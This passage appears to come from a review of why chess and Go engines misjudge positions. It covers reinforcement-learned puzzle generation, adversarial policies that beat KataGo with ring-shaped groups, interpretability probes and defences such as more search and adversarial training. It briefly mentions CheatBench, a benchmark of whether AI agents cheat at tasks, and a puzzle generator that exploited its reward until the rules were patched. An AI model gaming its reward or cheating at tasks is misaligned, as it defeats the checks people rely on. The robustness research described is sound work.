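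They then used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network to produce more of whatever earns a reward. A position earned 1 point if it passed two checks, 0 if it was legal but failed either check, and −2 if it was illegal. The first check used Stockfish to test whether one move gave much better winning chances than every other. The second scored how counter-intuitive that move was. The score depended mainly on how deep Stockfish had to search before it first picked the move it finally settled on, with a small deduction if the move was a capture. The team chose this formula by trying different combinations of search statistics on 84 hand-picked examples, and tested it on 41 others.

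After this training, 2.5 per cent of the network's positions qualified, compared with 2.1 per cent of Lichess puzzles. The team had to make several corrections to reach this rate. At first the network produced the same high-scoring puzzle repeatedly, so the team rewarded a position only if it and its solution differed enough from earlier ones. The network also filled the board with extra queens and knights, so the team removed the reward for any position with more pieces of a type than a game starts with.

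Some positions scored well only because the defender could delay the solution with a series of checks, a flaw familiar from the horizon effect. A person may see at once that the checks achieve nothing.

### The double rook sacrifice

Feng and colleagues give this example of a generated puzzle, with White to move and win:

| | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | f2 | a7 | f6, f7 | g5 | b4 |
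| Black | g8 | g4 | b8, d8 | – | b5, c6, d7, f5, h7 |

White's only winning move is to move the rook from f6 to g6, with check. This looks like a blunder, because the rook stops protecting the other rook, on f7, and is itself unprotected on g6. Black can take either one.

If the king takes the rook on f7, White moves the queen back to a1, where it controls the long diagonal towards Black's king. Black's h-pawn takes the other rook. The queen goes to f6 with check, the king returns to g8, and White's bishop moves to h6, threatening mate on g7. White has a queen, a bishop and a pawn against a queen, two rooks and five pawns, but Black has no good defence. Black's queen can give check from several squares, but White can capture it on each one. If Black starts by taking the rook on g6, White plays the same queen move and the two lines soon reach the same position.

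White can still miss the win near the end by taking the pawn on g6 with check instead of moving the bishop. A search must look nine half-moves ahead to reach the mate, and further if Black delays it by giving up the queen. At shallower depths, White is far behind on a count of the pieces. Feng and colleagues report that even Stockfish takes a moment to find the rook move, after which it evaluates the position as clearly winning for White.

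Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, asked Amatzia Avni, an international master of chess composition, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler to review a booklet of the best puzzles. Only this puzzle impressed all three. Avni wrote that a player would not consider the rook move first, and Sadler found the queen's retreat typical of engines and hard for people to spot. The reviewers called some of the other puzzles trivial and others unrealistic, and found the collection less deep than traditional endgame studies.

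### Puzzles that are slow for Stockfish

The booklet also has a section of generated positions in which Stockfish needs a long search to find the best move. Feng and colleagues think the search is long because the many pieces on the board create many lines to examine. They don't report how long Stockfish took or what score it gave in the meantime, so it may solve these positions slowly without scoring them strongly in favor of the wrong side.

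The team's players had noticed something similar in the highest-scoring puzzles, where the browser version of Stockfish often changed its evaluation after a few seconds. They didn't think these puzzles were as good as those in chess books, because many depended on brute calculation, very long mates or long series of exchanges.

The method cannot find every position that misleads an engine, because a position earns a reward only if Stockfish eventually finds the solution. If Stockfish gives a fortress the same wrong score at every depth, the formula measures no difference between the short and long searches. If the long search is wrong, the network can even earn a reward for a false solution.

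### What the ratings say about people

Eight players with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400 compared ten puzzles from each of four sources. The sources were chess books, Lichess, the trained network's highest-scoring output, and the booklet, for which people had made the final selection. The players scored every puzzle from 0 to 3, and the averages were:

| | Books | Lichess | Network | Booklet |
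|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-intuitive | 2.05 | 1.70 | 1.98 | 2.12 |
| Creative | 2.39 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.48 |
| Difficult | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.39 |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the booklet beat the books on the first two measures. But the booklet's lead for counter-intuitiveness is only 0.07, while the standard deviation of each score is about 0.2. With ten puzzles from each source, that isn't good evidence of a difference. The gap between the booklet and Lichess is more convincing. All 40 puzzles had passed the engine's checks, so a position can satisfy the formula without surprising people much.

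The players rated how surprising the solutions were, not whether the positions misled them. Nobody recorded whether they found the winning move or had them judge who was winning before they knew the solution. They also knew that each position was a puzzle. Someone who sees the double rook sacrifice in a puzzle booklet has more reason to consider absurd moves than someone who reaches the same position in a game.

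Lichess puzzle ratings are better evidence of actual mistakes. The site treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the user and the puzzle, so a puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it. Across about 36,000 puzzles, the correlation between this rating and the counter-intuitiveness score was 0.34, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Puzzles that take Stockfish longer are therefore somewhat harder for people, but the score accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in difficulty.

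An earlier version of the formula did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.37, although it didn't include how deep Stockfish had to search. It was based mostly on whether the player was in check and whether the best move was a check or a capture. For people, the type of move may therefore matter at least as much as how long an engine takes to find it.

Even these ratings measure wrong moves, not wrong judgments about who is winning. To measure how often such positions cause those misjudgments, researchers would have to mix them with similar positions in which the sacrifice fails, and ask players who is winning without telling them which are which.

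## Why do Go programs misjudge groups that amateurs read correctly?

Some Go positions that a beginner can learn in a minute how to win are too hard for KataGo. Wang and colleagues built one by hand. It is Black's turn, and a black wall of separate columns almost surrounds a large white group on the right. Each gap in the wall has two empty points. Black can close a gap by playing on either point, but White must occupy both to break through.

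Black wins by following a simple rule. If White plays in a gap, Black takes the other point of the same gap. If White plays anywhere else, Black closes any gap that is still open.

To prove that this works, we can check that after each of Black's moves, every gap is either closed or completely empty. This is true after Black's first move, which closes one gap and leaves the others alone. If White then plays in an open gap, only one of its points is taken, and Black closes it with the other. If White plays elsewhere, all the open gaps are still empty and Black closes one of them. So White never gets both points of a gap. Each black move closes one gap, so a wall with k gaps is complete after k moves. Black can then capture the white group. (The proof assumes that White cannot capture part of the wall first or make the surrounded group safe, and Wang and colleagues' description of the board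 rules both out.)

When KataGo plays both sides, however, Black loses 40 per cent of the games. Since the position is a forced win for Black, Black must have made at least one mistake in each loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is the length of the task, because Black has to get every reply right and even a small chance of error on each one adds up, as it does when a person analyses a long line. A person who has understood the rule can apply it every time, whereas KataGo has to find each reply by a new search.

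### Training an opponent for one engine

The hand-built board looks nothing like a normal game and would probably never arise in one KataGo played. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the *victim*, in complete games. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It cannot see the numbers inside the victim's network, but it can run the network on any position to see which moves the victim favours.

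The adversary uses this in its search. A minimax calculation assumes that the opponent finds the best reply. The adversary's search instead draws the victim's replies from the victim's own policy output. If π(q | p) is the probability which that output gives to the move from position p to position q, the search estimates

$$U(p)=\begin{cases}\max_{q\in M(p)}U(q) & \text{if the adversary is to move}\\ \sum_{q\in M(p)}\pi(q\mid p)\,U(q) & \text{if the victim is to move}\end{cases}$$

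where U is the adversary's chance of winning. Suppose the victim has one move that saves the game, and its policy gives that move a probability of 1 per cent. The position's true value is a loss for the adversary, but U is 99 per cent. The adversary therefore heads for positions like this one, which an engine trained by self-play has less reason to seek out.

This calculation models the victim as playing without search. Wang and colleagues also tried running the victim's full search at each of its turns, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses.

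The adversary started with random settings and would have lost every game to a strong KataGo, so it first played early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and after reaching the strongest it played the same network with more and more search. It learned only from positions where it was to move, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network had six blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim. Training the most successful adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but only a million games to KataGo's 57 million.

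### Passing too early

The first adversary exploits the scoring rules. It takes one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, which the victim controls. When the victim passes, the adversary also passes, which ends the game. Human players would remove the scattered stones as dead, and the victim would win easily. Under the rules used here, such stones stay on the board unless they lie inside provably safe territory, so the victim gets no points for the areas around them and loses.

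Wang and colleagues looked at 250 games in which the victim played without search. It passed and lost in 247 of them, and played on and won in the other three. After its last move in every game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, its network receives the rules as an input, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play, so it was not playing by human rules. The position is also not too hard for a neural network to judge, since the adversary's own network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6 per cent of the games, and it won 98.8 per cent.

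The trick stops working once the victim uses 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also blocked it by not letting the victim pass until its only legal moves were inside its own provably safe territory, which they identified with Benson's algorithm. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games, so they trained a new one against the protected victim.

### How the victim loses a ring of stones

The new adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, with the passing protection switched off again. KataGo is far stronger than any person at that setting, and the adversary still won most of its games at much higher visit counts. It wins by getting KataGo to build a *cyclic group*, stones that form a closed loop around other stones, and then capturing it.

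Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 Black's estimated chance of winning is above 90 per cent. A strong human player would also have a large advantage there.

At move 20, White starts building a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere White stays close to the edges and lets Black take the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that it can ignore several white moves there.

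From move 74, White uses the "dead" stones as the middle of a trap. Black's stones surround them in a ring, and over more than a hundred moves White surrounds the ring from outside. Black could save its group at any time with simple moves, and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might find those moves.

Move 189 is Black's last chance to save the ring by playing at one particular point, but Black plays elsewhere. (Pelrine's commentary assigns move 189 to White in one sentence, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the diagram marks the point where Black should have played.) The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

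Partway through training, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by luring it into forming a large group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo would then connect two parts of the group by filling one of its last two liberties, and lose the whole group. Even a moderate search defeated this attack, because the capture was only a move or so away. The adversary later switched to rings, and towards the end of training it learned to make them harder to save in time.

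An early, weak version of KataGo became less vulnerable to the adversary as the adversary improved. When far ahead, this version made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Wang and colleagues don't think it detected the traps.

Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost. In each, the victim had still formed a ring or was one stone short of one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape, sometimes because its search assumed the victim would not defend, while the real victim was searching and about to defend.

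### The victim's estimate before the capture

The victim estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of a game it eventually loses. The estimate then falls sharply, often just one move before the capture.

In some games it swings back and forth first. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the numbers for a game in which KataGo, with 4,096 visits per move, lost its ring at move 273:

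| Move | 248 | 250 | 254 | 266 | 268 | 272 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's estimated chance of winning | 91% | <1% | >99% | <1% | 99% | <1% |

A ko fight was going on during these moves. The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

In the game that Pelrine analysed, Black could still have won until move 189, so a high estimate of Black's chances was correct before then, even though Black went on to lose. After move 189, a high estimate was wrong.

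Such a wrong verdict can last long into a game. In one of Pelrine's games against a KataGo program, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, although it still had several liberties. The program played on for nearly 40 moves and resigned only after Pelrine captured the ring.

### A weak player with a strong trick

The adversary plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues put it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Tony Wang, a novice himself, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. *Human games* shows that he also beat the adversary that relies on early passing, by more than 250 points each time.

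The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so a result against one opponent is weak evidence of general strength. The games against people put the adversary at a slight disadvantage, because it predicted their moves as if KataGo were playing. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped it much, because its tricks often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

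The public games show that ordinary players can beat the adversary, but not that they read the rings correctly, since a person might win by never building one. Pelrine judges, as an expert, that amateurs would see the danger, but Wang and colleagues report no test in which amateurs had to say whether the groups were alive. The judgement is plausible because the saving moves are simple.

Pelrine also learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without any help from a computer. The method has three stages:

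1. Build a small group and let the program surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program defends.

Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. Pelrine also beat it when it started with three, five and nine extra stones. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many gaps at move 141, and the program could easily have made its ring-shaped group safe or captured important white stones. It did neither, lost the group and resigned.

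Other programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary had not trained against them and was predicting their moves as if they were KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was searching 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

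David Wu, who created KataGo, compared the programs more directly by showing them the positions. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he reports that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a fourth program, MiniGo, badly misjudged cyclic groups, as KataGo did. The adversary's low win rates against the others may therefore reflect how hard it was to steer them into such positions more than how well they judged them.

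### Counting round a loop

Wu thinks the mistake comes from how information travels through KataGo's network. The network is *convolutional*, which means that each layer combines the information at every point with the information at the neighbouring points. Information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, one step per layer, which Wu compares to "a game of telephone".

Such a network could learn to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. Each stone adds its own liberties to the totals coming from one direction and passes the sum on in the other. In a simplified version, let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and assume that no liberty touches two stones of the group. Let N(i) be the stones of the same group next to i. The total that stone i sends to a neighbouring stone j is then

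$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\in N(i),\;k\ne j}m_{k\to i}$$

At the end of a branch there is no other neighbour, so the total is just ℓᵢ. The method works inwards from the ends and counts each liberty once. But a ring has no ends to start from, and if it has L liberties, following the formula once around it gives m = m + L, which is impossible unless L is zero.

A person counting liberties by hand stops on getting back to the first stone, but in a network the total would keep growing from layer to layer. In a ring of 20 stones with five liberties, for example, a running total would go round twice in 40 layers and reach ten. Another total travelling in the opposite direction would also reach ten, and adding the two would make the group appear to have 20 liberties instead of five.

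Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few of the network's layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such rings come up constantly. But Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

A network that treats every large ring of stones as safe will sometimes be right by accident, so self-play puts little pressure on it to learn a harder method. Players call an eye *false* if the stones around it don't all connect, because the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. But if the group forms a ring, those stones may connect through the rest of the ring, which can make a false eye as good as a real one. Players call a group that lives this way a *two-headed dragon*. Wu, posting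 as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, says programs were known to misjudge two-headed dragons before anyone trained an adversary to produce rings.

Wu is more than 70 per cent confident that the problem comes mainly from this kind of network combined with a shortage of examples. The estimate was based on testing the networks from outside, and nobody had found the running totals inside one.

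KataGo's programmers had noticed that networks sometimes miscount the liberties of large groups, so they gave it liberty counts as an input. If KataGo still overestimates ring-shaped groups, the error probably lies in some other quantity that it has to compute itself, rather than in the liberty counts.

Wu suggests two candidates in comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero. One is what Wu calls "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. If a group has two liberties but the opponent needs a preparatory move before filling one of them, the capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties. The other is eyes. A group with many liberties can still be dead, but one with two eyes is alive almost regardless of what surrounds it. If the network counts one eye twice, it should therefore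 be very confident that the group is alive, which fits well with the victim's estimates of 99 per cent.

### Boards that differ only in the loop

If the loop causes the error, opening it should correct the program's evaluation. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of boards. In the first pair, which they built by hand, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones closes or opens a ring around other stones. The swap doesn't change the score, any group's liberties, which groups are alive, or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards completely differently.

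They made a second pair from one of Pelrine's games against KataGo by changing the colour of a single stone. This time the score changes by at most one point, too little to affect who is winning, and everything else stays the same. Again, many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

Two such verdicts cannot both be right, as with the consistency checks on chess engines. Here we also know which one is wrong, because the ring is dead on both boards of each pair. We know this from an expert's reading of the positions, since nobody has run an exact solver on a full Go board. But the positions are simple, and the capture in the original game confirms part of the reading.

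Wu made similar changes to many positions that the adversary had produced. The misjudgement disappeared when Wu cut the ring, even if the group inside was still completely surrounded. It didn't matter whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside. One reader objected that liberties could not fully explain the misjudgement, because KataGo solves other life-and-death problems where the liberties lie inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since KataGo solves them when there is no large loop and fails when there is one.

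These comparisons are the best evidence for any part of the explanation. They show that in these positions the closed loop causes the misjudgment, rather than the number of liberties or the surrounded stones. But the results would be the same whether the network was overcounting liberties or eyes, or had learned that large rings are usually safe.

The role of the convolutional network is also in doubt. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a program with a *vision transformer*, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly, and found that it also loses to attacks with rings. So a program can have this weakness without passing information from neighbour to neighbour. They consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since an engine that only plays copies of itself may never have its rings attacked. That fits the other half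 of Wu's explanation, the shortage of examples. KataGo may still count round the loop as Wu describes, since two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons.

### Layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked inside KataGo's network for signs of the mistake. Each layer of the 40-block network produces 256 grids, called *channels*, with one number for each point of the board. They ran the network without search on both boards of a pair and compared the numbers layer by layer.

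At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, although the boards themselves differed by only one or two stones. Earlier layers had no comparable differences. The same channels stood out when the team compared KataGo with a later version whose training included some positions with rings. On a board with a closed ring, this training had changed the channels' values in much the same way as opening the ring did.

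The team added two more pairs of boards as checks. In one, the ring was alive whether or not it was closed, and the difference was still visible but fainter. In the other, the ring was open on both boards, and moving an unrelated stone had no such effect on these channels. The channels therefore seem to respond to the loop rather than to any small change.

The channels' role is less clear. The retrained network had already begun to differ noticeably from the old one at around layers 16 to 22, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the mistake may start there and only show most clearly at layer 26. They didn't alter the channels to test whether KataGo's verdict would change, so the activity might cause the wrong verdict or might be a by-product of some other calculation that does.

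### Ladders, an older weakness

Before anyone attacked KataGo with ring-shaped groups, programmers knew that neural networks had trouble with ladders, the diagonal chases that beginners learn to read early. ELF OpenGo often mishandled them, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

Neither a ladder nor a ring can be judged reliably from one part of the board. Each step of a ladder involves only a few neighbouring points, but the result may depend on a single stone on the other side of the board, which the ladder reaches only after dozens of moves. Each part of a ring looks like part of any other large group, and only the whole shape shows that it closes. Wang and colleagues, citing discussions with Wu, report that even with thousands of visits per move, programs without special help still misread ladders.

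KataGo avoids misreading ladders because its input includes a map of them. Its programmers could supply this map because they knew about the weakness and could describe the correct answer exactly. Nobody had thought of doing the same for ring-shaped groups because, according to Wang and colleagues, it was not known that an opponent could produce them so reliably.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examined how Leela Zero judges ladders, which it has to do without help. Using *activation patching*, the researchers ran the network on two positions, copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and checked whether the output changed. Only a small part of the network was responsible for recognising whether a stone on the diagonal would break a ladder. One channel was far more important than the rest, and it appeared almost as early in the network as possible.

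This is stronger evidence than the comparison at layer 26, because the researchers changed the component and observed the effect. They suggested looking for a liberty-counting mechanism that would explain the attack with rings, but did not look for one themselves.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies similar methods to chess to study how a network represents future moves. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a new kind of Go network on 24 of the adversary's games and attributes the misjudged rings to poor handling of the board as a whole. This explanation is compatible with Wu's account but doesn't identify which calculation goes wrong.

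Wu recommends that anyone who wants to find it start with eyes, because the network only has to count them up to two. A group's fighting liberties are harder to study because their number can vary with the purpose of the fight, and a ko can make that number impossible to express as a whole number.

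## Do more search, more training or different networks remove the errors?

Programmers can try to correct an engine without knowing which calculation in its network goes wrong, by letting it search longer, training it on the positions it misjudges, or changing the network. Each method has reduced the errors, but in 2024 researchers could still train adversaries that beat every version of KataGo they attacked, including one from May of that year.

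### How much search is enough?

Wang and colleagues could not measure the effect of search from win rates alone. An engine that searches more may win more often because it forms fewer rings, even if it judges them no better. Their adversary also chooses its moves as if the victim did no search, so its predictions are less accurate when the victim searches a lot.

Pelrine therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost while using 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions again with more visits. The table shows how many of its preferred moves were winning, losing or inconclusive. An inconclusive move is typically a threat that the opponent has to answer but that doesn't change the main fight.

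| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Losing | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

About 300 times as much search corrected eight of the ten mistakes. Those mistakes came from games against an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary produces harder positions. Pelrine picked five positions in the same way from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits, roughly a hundred times what programs use in computer tournaments.

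One reason is that the finished adversary makes its trap inescapable more moves before it captures the ring. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the early version with 25 wins by the finished one against KataGo at ten million visits. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the victim's last chance in the first group and 8.4 in the second, counting each stone as a move.

A capture only two moves further away can be much harder for a search to find. KataGo's network often misjudges the ring until just before the capture, so the search has to get almost that far before its evaluation changes. Suppose each correct move receives a tenth of the visits to the position before it. A capture six moves away then gets one visit in a million, and a capture eight moves away gets one in a hundred million. The real shares vary from move to move, and KataGo sometimes needs many visits even for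 much shorter traps. In six of the early adversary's 25 wins, the capture came only three moves after the last chance to avoid it. KataGo solved five of these with 500,000 visits, but the sixth took more than a million.

In complete games, the finished adversary's win rate fell from 97 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move to 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. These results are all for KataGo's strongest network as of June 2022.

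### Teaching KataGo about rings

KataGo's programmers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play training games from positions in which a ring was already under attack. KataGo learned from the results what happens to such rings. As Go players found other versions of the trap, the programmers added them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

This stopped the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against it with only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

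The table combines the earlier results with those Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024. Its last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including the versions it was built from, with the power used to train its victim.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Adversary wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary wins with more search | Adversary's computing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
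| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536) | 9% |

Wang and colleagues put the first share at 14 per cent because they had a lower estimate of the computation used to train KataGo. Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent doesn't mean that KataGo got worse at judging rings.

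The last two rows show how quickly an attack can become effective again. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary against the May network, and it learned to produce a larger, oblong ring. This took 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7 per cent of the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo up to that point.

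Pelrine also learned this attack and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The attack designed for that network was harder for a person to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make it work once, at 512 visits.

### An unnecessary gift

Tseng and colleagues also restarted training from a very early version of the adversary, which had not yet learned to use rings. Training this version against the December 2023 network exposed a different mistake.

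The mistake involves *superko*, a rule that forbids recreating any earlier board position. KataGo adds a second stone to one that the adversary can capture, and the adversary takes both. KataGo then needs to recapture a single stone, but that would recreate the position from before it added the second stone. The move is therefore illegal, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Adding the stone gains KataGo nothing even if superko doesn't apply, and its network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids.

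This adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December network at 512 visits, although Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network is already stronger than any person at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6 per cent of the computing power used to train the network. But the adversary's win rate fell sharply when the network used more than about 1,000 visits. After Wu added some of the adversary's positions to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network.

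Pelrine could make the gift attack work against KataGo without search, but not at 256 or 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think this is because the attack needs KataGo to search that part of the board enough to choose the gift, but not enough to see the damage, which comes within a few moves. The more KataGo searches, the harder it is for an attacker to arrange this. More search is therefore a good defence against the gift, but a much weaker one against rings, where the attacker can make the decisive move long before the capture.

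### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's programmers had been adding positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues tried a more systematic method, starting with the June 2022 network as the victim and the original adversary as its opponent. In each round, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the current adversary. The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. They then trained the adversary against the improved victim.

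After nine rounds, the victim lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 90 per cent but not the number of visits. Training that adversary took 26 per cent of the computing power that went into the victim, counting all the earlier rounds.

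The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, and the nine attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took eight GPU-days and the attack that followed took 1,195. Defending against an adversary that has stopped learning takes little compute because the adversary tends to build much the same shape in every game, and the victim only has to learn to handle that shape. The next adversary takes longer to train, but it needs to find only one version of the trap that the victim hasn't learned.

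The versions differed mainly in what was inside the ring. The second adversary put a very large group there. From the fourth to the sixth round, the inside group was small and stood at the edge of the adversary's territory. The next two adversaries used ko fights, and the ninth made a small diamond. A person hardly needs to distinguish between these, because the same defence works against all of them. The inside group has few liberties, so the victim can capture it before losing the ring. If the victim had learned this rule, changing the shape should not have helped the adversary so much.

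The training did make the victim harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final version, without letting them practise on the victims from earlier rounds. These adversaries won 81 and 91 per cent of their games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. One was trained with just 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the victim, so longer training might have succeeded. It is hard to predict how such training will go. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that also worked against long searches.

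The victim became slightly weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, it lost 66 per cent of its games against the network it had started from, though it was still far stronger than any person. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. Finding those attacks takes the most resources, and nobody knows how many would be enough.

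### A transformer with the same weakness

The vision transformer that also lost to rings learned Go from scratch through self-play. Tseng and colleagues completed it in January 2024 and estimate that, with 32,768 visits per move, it plays at the level of the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring, and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out by hand.

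The transformer even misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board. Black is winning in that position, but with 512 visits the transformer put White's chance of winning at 80 per cent. When the researchers swapped one stone to open the ring, the estimate dropped to 2 per cent. More search helped here, lowering the estimate to 6.5 per cent at 2,048 visits with the ring still closed.

Training the adversary, including its earlier training against KataGo, took more than four times as many GPU-days as the 563 used to train the transformer. The transformer was also much weaker than KataGo and had never trained on positions chosen to teach it about rings. The test therefore shows that changing the type of network is not enough by itself, but a transformer trained on many such positions might do better.

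Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformer for comparison. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have a slight advantage. In 2024, ResTNet, which combines the two designs, also did better than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of ring positions, but it still got some wrong.

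### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network is no longer KataGo's strongest. That month, the project began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. The project has since changed its search and its network design.

KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), a page of release notes, describes a search feature added in October 2025. When a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a strong move it had missed several moves in, the feature makes KataGo much more likely to take that move into account if the user steps back to an earlier position. An expert who suspects a mistake can therefore guide KataGo to the critical position and then have it re-evaluate the earlier ones. The feature was experimental and off by default. It is meant for analysis, and during a game nobody guides KataGo to the right position.

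KataGo's May 2026 release let programmers train transformers for it, although the engine could not yet use them. The finished networks followed later in the year. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of users' Go games, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they give significantly stronger analysis with the same amount of search, and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That claim is about fights in general, and it is an open question whether the new networks can withstand an adversary trained specifically against them.

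Older network designs are also still in use. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, uses KataGo version 1.18.2 as a Go opponent, with a network of the same design as the May 2024 one.

### A team of different chess players

In 2021, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested versions of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on fortresses. Even the best network had not solved all of them after a million visits, often because it had explored the right move too little. Steingrimsson suggested that a varied group of engines might do better. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes such a group, AZ_db, which researchers at DeepMind built from players that make different mistakes.

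AZ_db is a version of AlphaZero with ten players. They share one network, which has an extra input indicating which player is active. Player 0 trains only to win, while the other nine are also rewarded for playing differently from the rest of the team.

The program describes a player's style by where the pieces usually stand. Let φ list the positions of the pieces and the castling rights after a move, and let ψᵢ be the average of φ over player i's games. If player j has the most similar style, player i's reward for being different is

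$$r_i=\left(1-\left(\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert}{\ell}\right)^3\right)\varphi\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j)$$

When the two styles are less than ℓ apart, the large bracket is positive, and player i earns more by putting pieces where player j rarely does. When they are further apart, the bracket is negative, and the reward makes the styles more similar again. This keeps the players from becoming so unusual that they play badly.

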